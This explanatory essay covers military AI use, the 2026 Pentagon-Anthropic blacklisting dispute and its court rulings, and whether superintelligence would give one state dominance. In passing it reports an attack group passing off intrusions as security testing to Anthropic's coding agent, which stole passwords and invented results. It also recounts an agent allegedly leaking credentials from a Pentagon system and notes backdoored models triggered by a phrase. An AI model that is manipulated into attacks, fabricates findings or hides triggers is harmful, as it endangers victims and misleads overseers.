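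DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the PLA needs a proprietary model less than the Pentagon does. But foreign analysts can also download the same base model and look for weaknesses, though they can't see any military data the PLA may have used to retrain it.

### Other states and foreign customers

For years, Israel has used AI to suggest targets. Its Gospel and Lavender systems are military tools, but the Israeli army has also relied on American commercial products. The Associated Press found in 2025 that the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been in the week before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The army used Microsoft's cloud to store and search intelligence from mass surveillance, including transcribed and translated calls.

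Other Middle Eastern governments have received American help. Brennan cites reports that Central Command used a Maven-like tool to support Saudi targeting and intelligence sharing against the Houthis in Yemen. The command has also announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

A hostile intelligence service can use an American model by opening an account. In 2025, a Chinese group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the company's coding agent in cyberattacks, telling the model that the work was defensive security testing. The model searched for weaknesses, stole passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. But it exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work by hand, which slowed an operation that depended on speed.

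Anthropic reported further use of its models linked to Iran and China in September 2026. Such disclosures depend on a company that can see its customers' requests and chooses to publish what it finds. A foreign intelligence service can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though the model would be less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

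### Weighing speed against secrecy

Fast targeting can help an army strike a missile launcher before it moves, but it doesn't help commanders judge whether destroying another 1,000 targets will end the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Cooper was telling Washington that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

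The case for greater accuracy is weaker because the Pentagon has published no error rates for Maven in Iran. CSIS estimated that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. At 400 a day, a 1% misidentification rate would put four wrong targets on the list daily. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. A fair test would therefore compare people working with and without Maven on the same targets, with the same time to decide.

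AI also removes a practical limit on surveillance. Agencies that recorded millions of calls used to need people to listen to them, so most calls went unheard. Software can now transcribe, translate and search them all. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian and its partners reported on the mass collection of Palestinians' calls. Microsoft could act because the data were on its cloud. It would have been less likely to learn of similar work on a government's own classified network.

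Contractors can expose secrets even when the model's owner follows the rules. WIRED reported in October 2026 that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system on an unclassified network. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports that the agent apparently operated there for about two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found that the allegations had no merit, and the Pentagon would not discuss the systems' status. The reporting does not show that an attacker exploited the leak or that classified data left the Pentagon.

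There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an enemy that knew which objects Maven misread could disguise its launchers accordingly. But inspectors and members of Congress with security clearances could examine error rates in private, and the Pentagon could release findings about a past strike with sensitive details removed. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results. He said militaries rarely ask for features that help protect civilians, so developers don't supply them. After Minab, Palantir added a tool to Maven that rechecks old intelligence and flags reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies.

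## Who decides what a military may do with a company's model?

Palantir could decide for itself to give Maven a tool that flags doubtful targets. A supplier can also forbid a use outright, though the Pentagon holds that no vendor may forbid a legal use. Anthropic refused to drop two such bans. In 2026 the dispute led to an ultimatum, a blacklisting and two opposing court rulings.

### What a supplier controls on a classified network

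A company that runs a model on its own computers can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what customers ask, or withdraw the service. The Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, have no connection to outside networks, as IBTimes UK notes, so a developer cannot monitor or access a model running there.

| Limit | On the company's own service | On a classified network |
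|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company can look for breaches and close the account | The terms still bind the customer, but the company can't see a breach |
| Trained refusals | They work unless someone finds a jailbreak | They still work, because they are part of the weights |
| Monitoring | Software can spot and block a request as it arrives | Any records stay with the government |
| Withdrawal | The service can stop within hours | The company can withhold new versions, but the installed copy keeps running |

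*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how this worked for Claude Gov, the national-security version of Claude. Software gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not directly see what the military did with the model.

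Trained refusals apply more widely but are less precise, because a model usually can't verify who is asking or why. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The Pentagon's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly.

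### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had not treated those limits as a security risk.

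In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft language by email from December until early March.

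Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats conflict, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

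Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that the Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began on 28 February.

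The formal designations followed in early March under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a defence system. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. (Grogan cites the second provision as section 1323, but Anthropic's appeal was against a notice under section 4713.) The wider wording of section 4713 partly explains why Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other.

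### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California over section 3252 and one in Washington over section 4713, because only the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit hears challenges under section 4713. Judge Lin suspended the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she permanently struck it down, along with the ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic. The company won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

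Lin noted that the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door after the military had installed it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, and their evidence was largely the company's criticism of the Pentagon in the press. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for protected speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract right after the blacklisting, telling Anthropic in one message "we are very close here". Lin accepted throughout that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

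The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts supervising how the military obtains AI during an ongoing war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

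Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that section 4713 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more and so block work the department considered authorised. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims against the second designation. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the first designation, ETV Bharat reports, but found that a supplier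 can be a risk under section 4713 without a bad motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's point about updates is stronger than it may look. Staff would have to carry any update into an isolated network and could test it first, but tests can miss a hidden behaviour. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, have trained models to behave normally until a certain phrase appears. But this risk applies to every supplier of a proprietary model, so it can't explain why the Pentagon blacklisted only one.

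Together, the rulings allow a contractor to use Claude in its other business but not in its work for the Pentagon. Civilian agencies may also use Claude.

### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance.

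Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had become public by early December, so the second designation still stood.

Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the last of the Pentagon's classified work was due to move off Claude by the end of September. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions in the court record and are hard to reconcile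 with the military's use of Claude inside Maven during the war.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, is an example of how the ban hurts the government itself. In June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). By August, the agency had Mythos despite the ban. In May, Michael had called Mythos a "separate national security moment" because of its skill at finding and repairing software flaws. The exception makes it harder to argue that Anthropic might poison its own software. It does less to weaken the narrower worry about refusals, because Anthropic does not object to the NSA looking for flaws.

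### Why the department rejects a vendor's limits

The Pentagon's first argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military uses a model, and nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer made this argument in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that a company may criticise the government or decline its business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

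The second argument is practical. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work throughout an operation, because a refusal halfway through could lead to deaths. A dispute over the meaning of "mass surveillance" could also delay an urgent intelligence task, even if the model never refused a request.

The democratic argument is weakest when a use is legal only because nobody foresaw it. American agencies can buy records of people's movements that phone apps have collected, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did so without a warrant. Few officials could read through millions of such records, but a model could combine them with other purchased data and profile everyone who attended a protest. Each purchase might be lawful even though no legislature voted for the result, and voters cannot punish officials for a programme they don't know exists.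 Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore leaves the decision largely to officials and their lawyers, working in secret, until Congress or a court intervenes.

The practical argument justifies choosing another supplier, and the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work within seven months of the ultimatum. But that argument does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from using Claude in their civilian business.

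### Why Anthropic kept two exceptions

Anthropic defended the exception for autonomous weapons by saying that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. For the surveillance exception, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

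Missile defence is a difficult case for the first exception. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, too little time for a person to approve each shot. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980, and in automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. A rule against all autonomous weapons would forbid this system, which protects sailors and has been tested for decades. However, Anthropic's ban covered only its own model, and a defensive gun does not need a language model. Anthropic's objection would weaken if tests showed that a future Claude made fewer mistakes than a crew, but the company and the Pentagon never agreed on who would judge that.

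The exception also does not cover the use in Iran that caused the most concern, which was Claude's help in preparing target lists. Anthropic allowed this as long as a person made the final decision. A contract that mentions only autonomous weapons gives the company no grounds to object if that person approves each target within seconds.

The surveillance exception rests on a political judgment, not on doubts about reliability. A perfectly accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective and, to Anthropic, more dangerous. Many Americans may share the company's judgment, but the department has a fair point that such judgments belong to elected officials. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two exceptions into law, and "all lawful uses" would then no longer cover the uses they rule out.

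### The comparison with Starlink

SpaceX's Starlink satellites provided much of the Ukrainian army's internet access after Russia invaded in 2022. That September, Ukraine asked the company to extend coverage to Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused. He later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war.

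Musk's decision comes closer to the private veto that the Pentagon fears than anything Anthropic did. He decided on a single operation and could enforce his decision at once because SpaceX ran the network. Anthropic set two general limits in advance, had no way to enforce them on a classified network, and by Amodei's account never objected to a particular operation. Ukraine also had no comparable service to switch to, whereas the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified networks by 1 May 2026.

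The American government gained more say over the terms of Starlink service in Ukraine by becoming a paying customer, under a contract with SpaceX that the Pentagon confirmed in June 2023. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude partly with Grok, from Musk's own AI company. A clause on lawful use would not stop an owner from withdrawing a hosted service during a crisis. A copy of the model on the government's own machines gives better protection, and the Pentagon already had that kind of arrangement with Claude Gov.

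Competition also limits what one supplier's refusal can achieve. Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in every contract, so the eight companies presumably accepted some version of it. Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon by some months and started a public argument, but it did not keep a frontier model out of either use. It did little visible harm to the company, which went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small supplier dependent on defence contracts probably could not have afforded to refuse.

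### Who checks the state?

If suppliers can't see how a military uses their models, someone else has to monitor that use. Courts can do so only when a person with a grievance sues. Anthropic could sue because it knew that the government had blacklisted it, but people under secret surveillance usually don't know about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to foreign-intelligence wiretaps because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted or would soon intercept their calls. A court's refusal in April to suspend Anthropic's designation also suggests that judges will be slow to interfere while American forces are fighting.

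Congress has more power, since its committees can summon officials, read classified files and withhold funding. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and a former congressional investigator expects inquiries into policy on AI and drones, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The obvious place for rules on military AI is the yearly defence policy bill, which has stalled in the Senate and may slip into 2027. Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to handle those requests with his staff, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. A committee that asked a developer about misuse would therefore also be dealing with the White House.

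Several bills would give legislators more information. One Senate bill covers incident reports by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders when it learns of a serious incident, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Both would help with accidents that a company can observe, but a supplier in Anthropic's position would have had nothing to report about the school in Minab, because it could not see how Central Command used Claude.

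Testing before purchase could catch an unreliable model before it reaches a commander. The Pentagon has an independent office for this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but in May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half, to 46 people. The NSA-led review of frontier models focuses on hacking ability, so it can't replace this testing, and the White House has decided to keep the review's framework secret. De Mooy accepts that the tests may need to stay classified but wants officials to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as they have long done for encryption and computer hardware. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it assesses models it wants to use.

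As a further check, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that outside experts get access to developers' models and internal safety assessments and say publicly whether they agree with the company's conclusions. Developers would also report major safety incidents to the government within 15 days, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data were a limited trial of the idea, though the company still decided what METR could publish. Evaluators of this kind might discover that a model is too unreliable for targeting, but they would not discover that an agency was using it to follow protesters, because that evidence is on the agency's network.

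Anyone inspecting how the state uses a model needs access to the military's records. Claude Gov already scores prompts for risk, and Anthropic cannot see the results. The Pentagon's inspector general or cleared congressional staff could review such scores from any supplier's model without revealing military operations to the company. Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, which puts the office's independence in doubt, so Congress would probably have to write its own staff's access into law.

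## Would a state that alone held superintelligence dominate the others?

Congress could inspect how an American agency uses AI, but foreign governments cannot. Some strategists fear that one state will acquire an AI so capable that no other state could resist it. They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the administration's. Their argument has several steps, all of which must be true for it to hold.

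### The argument

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Under the stricter definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the holder must also be able to keep that position indefinitely. The argument that superintelligence would provide such an advantage has five premises:

1. Developers can build superintelligence.
2. One state gets it before the others.
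3. That state keeps its lead long enough to use it.
4. The lead converts into military power, even against states with nuclear weapons.
5. Rivals cannot respond in time.

Hendrycks and colleagues state the fourth premise most strongly. They see superintelligence as a way to speed up all military invention, and write that a state with sole possession "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". They use *subnuclear dominance* for the case where a state could subdue its opponents with cyberweapons or advanced drones but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and *strategic monopoly* for the case where it could disarm them as well. They advise against trying for this, because they expect rivals to attack the project first.

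The comparison with the Aztecs is weaker than it seems, because Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies when he took Tenochtitlan in 1521, and smallpox had already killed many of the city's defenders.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, draw on statements by researchers and company leaders to reconstruct the argument that such a state would dominate, which they call the *dominance doctrine*. In this doctrine, AI systems first take over AI research, which widens the leading state's advantage. They then design new weapons and run automated industries. Finally, the leading state uses threats or force to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent.

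The doctrine also assumes that the state can control its own system. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt this. They think people would probably lose control if they let AI systems conduct AI research at full speed without supervision, in which case no state would win the race.

### Is superintelligence near, and who would get it first?

Experts disagree about the first premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since shortened, and many researchers now expect such AI within a decade. Segal still calls superintelligence "not a given", because it may require new kinds of models and further breakthroughs. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, acknowledges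 that progress has been fastest on problems with clear right and wrong answers, such as mathematics. Such problems are rare in strategy and diplomacy.

The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reasonably reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. But the difficulty is also a problem for the dominance doctrine, because nobody can show that a superintelligent system would defeat a nuclear deterrent if they cannot describe what the system would do.

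The United States is the most likely country to build superintelligence first. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has been American. But private companies built those models, so the American state would hold a superintelligence only if it could direct the company that made it.

Governments may also fail to notice when a state first develops superintelligence. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes how US weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior officials still did not believe the result. A new model in a data centre leaves no such trace, and its own developers might need months of testing to recognise how capable it was.

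### Would AI research speed itself up?

The third premise relies largely on AI taking over AI research, so that the best model helps its owner build a better one sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues call the fully automated version an *intelligence recursion*. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI running day and night, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the owner would make a decade's worth of AI progress in a year.

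Faster research does not always lead to runaway progress. Suppose AI raises the pace of research by 50%, the better models that result add another 25 percentage points, the next ones 12.5, and so on. The pace approaches double the original rate and levels off. If each gain is instead at least as large as the one before, the pace keeps rising until something else limits it, such as a shortage of chips.

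METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. This is good evidence that AI helps with AI research, but one speed-up does not show whether the next will be larger or smaller. There are reasons to expect smaller ones. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time, and running 10,000 AI researchers would use many of the same chips.

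Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models are improving faster than closed ones, which suggests that the leaders' advantage is not yet compounding. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's calculation that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and followers can copy methods that leaders had to discover, so this does not rule out the leaders pulling far ahead later.

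### What a lead of some months amounts to

If a capability doubles every *d* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). The table gives this factor for three leads and three doubling times.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

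With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lead is a twofold advantage and a twelve-month lead is an eightfold one. These advantages stay the same while the doubling time does, but grow if AI-driven research shortens it. Cotra (2026) therefore argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a company a few months ahead when AI begins to match human AI researchers could soon have a vastly more powerful system than its competitors.

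If one state's model can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, and a rival's can complete only one-hour tasks, the leader need not be militarily dominant. Its eightfold lead is in task length, and it does not have eight times as many ships or missiles. The rival can also have its staff divide long jobs into shorter ones, or let its model try several times.

The lead would matter most if the leading state's model had some decisive ability, such as finding every enemy submarine, that its rival's model lacked. The leading state would then have that ability to itself for about a year. In that time it would have to recognise the opportunity, build the equipment, train the crews and decide to act.

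### How a lead leaks away

Theft is the quickest way for a rival to catch up. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, take up about 1.56 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. A stolen closed model of similar size would be just as easy to carry. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) cited a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos as evidence that the company's security was too weak for such a dangerous model. Successful spies and embarrassed victims have little reason to announce a theft, so public reports are a poor guide to how often it happens.

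A thief also needs chips to run the model. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow details of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until 1949, partly because it first had to produce the plutonium. For a stolen AI model, the scarce resource is computing power, and Segal and Epoch AI estimate that the United States has at least five times as much as China. A Chinese laboratory with stolen weights could run the same model but far fewer copies of it. This makes computing power the most durable part of the American lead, although Pruet and colleagues leave open whether even a tenfold advantage would make scientific discovery decisively faster.

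In distillation, the rival's engineers open many accounts and train their own model on the stronger model's answers and any reasoning it displays, without access to its weights. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it.

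Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can use. A state that kept its superintelligence secret would prevent this kind of copying, but it would also give up the sales that pay for the chips. Developers who want to keep selling can make copying harder by hiding a model's reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts.

Engineers who change employers can take with them knowledge of which methods worked and which failed, even if they take no files. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, by Segal's figures, and many of them work in the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a secret American project would have to employ many Chinese nationals. Excluding them would reduce one risk of leaks but slow the work.

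Some researchers publish their methods, and open-weight developers publish the models as well. A rival may also find a secret method on its own. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but other researchers independently developed the idea and published it a few years later. Pruet and colleagues think a good enough model could in principle work out technical secrets without spying, but they leave open whether AI will reduce how long secrets last.

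### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found in a second comparison that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a capability doubled every four months, those lags would put American models ahead of Chinese ones by a factor of about 3.4, and closed models ahead of open-weight ones by a factor of two.

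Estimates of how far a single model trails the frontier vary with the tester. DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind when it came out in April 2026. American officials at CAISI put it eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December.

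It is unclear whether the gap between Chinese and American AI is closing. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the leading Chinese model 3% behind on LiveBench, a public set of tests, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

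In the same month, a revised index from the company Artificial Analysis gave the opposite impression. Private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train their models on, made up 60% of the new index's weight. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from three points to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The gap between the leader and the best model whose weights anyone could already download was 26 points. Some of the earlier catching up may therefore have come from training on public questions. But the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so the two versions do not measure quite the same thing.

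The model 12 points behind was Kimi K3.1 Pro. The engineer Sebastian Raschka found that it matched, on another Artificial Analysis scale, a closed model that Anthropic had released only 64 days before, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that it could reach nine months, because the US government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American developers had improved their defences against distillation. If so, governments can lengthen a lead by blocking some of the ways rivals catch up. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, such as the three that METR found at Anthropic, so the true American lead is probably longer than they indicate.

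### What can software do against submarines, factories and territory?

Better software can exploit flaws in an enemy's computers almost at once. Most other military uses also need equipment.

| Target | What better software could do | What the attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | Pick out faint signals from sensors | Sensors across whole oceans, and weapons within reach of every submarine |
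| Mobile missile launchers | Search satellite images and predict movements | Constant coverage and a way to recognise decoys |
| Command networks | Find and exploit flaws | A way into many separate systems, some of them isolated |
| Missiles in flight | Track and aim more accurately | Thousands of interceptors |
| Factories | Design products and run machines | Metals, electricity, machine tools and time |
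| Territory | Plan campaigns and steer drones | Soldiers or robots to hold the ground |

Missile submarines are the hardest test of such dominance, because states keep them at sea so that some would survive any attack. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. The field would then have made a century's progress by 2040, before the last of the new American Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. One possible advance is a superconducting sensor, which can detect the slight magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. Today's superconductors need extreme cold. Scientists are using AI to look for some that work at higher temperatures, but have not confirmed a breakthrough.

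The hunted side can also use AI. A Modern War Institute essay describes underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature, which would give an attacker many false targets to check. According to the essay, the old contest between hiding and finding would speed up, and any decisive lead could be brief and hard to recognise. Fearon likewise argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against such countermeasures.

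An attacker would also need near-perfect results. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker destroys or intercepts 99% of them. Three would still reach their targets, and losing three cities would outweigh almost any gain. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly argues that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the attacker could accept. Nobody could rehearse such a strike in full, so leaders would have to trust a plan that had never been tried.

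Aschenbrenner argues that an industrial explosion would overcome the shortage of equipment, with robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Those factories would need mines, power stations, machine tools and an initial supply of robots. China's manufacturing sector is much larger than America's, so even if the United States led in software, China might be quicker to mass-produce weapons once it had obtained or copied a good design.

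Pruet and colleagues suggest that a state could gain an advantage with less hardware if its AI planned further ahead than its rival's. Some military moves, such as rearranging supply lines, look attractive until their consequences appear several decisions later. A side whose AI can reliably look ten decisions ahead could set traps for a side that sees only five. The advantage would appear suddenly, once the stronger planner could look far enough ahead to foresee a trap's consequences. This works best when the planner has good information. A model that relies on false reports or outdated maps may plan many decisions ahead and still be wrong, as the errors over the school in Minab and the Chinese ship suggest.

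A state that alone held superintelligence would probably find it easier to dominate others short of nuclear war than to gain full strategic control over them. AI is already unusually strong at hacking, so a state with a large lead might disable an enemy's radars, ports and banks within hours and win a regional war. It could not safely push a nuclear-armed enemy to the point of collapse. Even when only the United States had nuclear weapons, between 1945 and 1949, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and did not want another war. A superintelligence might give leaders more ways to apply pressure, but they would still have to be willing to risk war.

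### Could rivals respond in time?

Rivals would gain time if the leading state's forces were slow to use its new system. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the armed services absorb it. He compared them to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The Modern War Institute cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who finds that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them often mattered more than inventing them first.

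In a recent example, Pentagon officials took more than six months after the break with Anthropic to move about 90% of the department's classified work from Claude to other models, although the replacements already existed and the change was a priority. That delay is close to China's average lag. A state that needs six months to switch models could use up most of a seven-month lead before its forces were ready to exploit it.

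People who expect fast change can answer that a superintelligence could help with its own adoption by rewriting old software, training staff and finding delays in purchasing. But commanders would still have to decide whether to trust it, and legislators would have to fund the equipment. A government that feared it had only months to act might skip the usual tests, making a serious mistake more likely.

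Rivals could use the delay to copy the system, disperse their missiles, build decoys or sabotage the leader's data centres. They could also make retaliation more automatic. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system that can pass on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such measures are much cheaper than matching a superintelligence, but they are also more dangerous, because a false alarm could start an unintended war. Rendall and colleagues warn that states might become quick to fire in a crisis even if their fear of a disarming strike was unfounded.

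The fifth premise is most plausible if progress is very fast and secret. If progress is gradual, rivals see each new ability while they can still counter it. A sudden jump inside a closed data centre would give them less warning, but the leader would still need to build whatever its system designed. Rivals can spot large orders for sensors, interceptors or drones much more easily than a new set of model weights.

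### Who would control the winning state?

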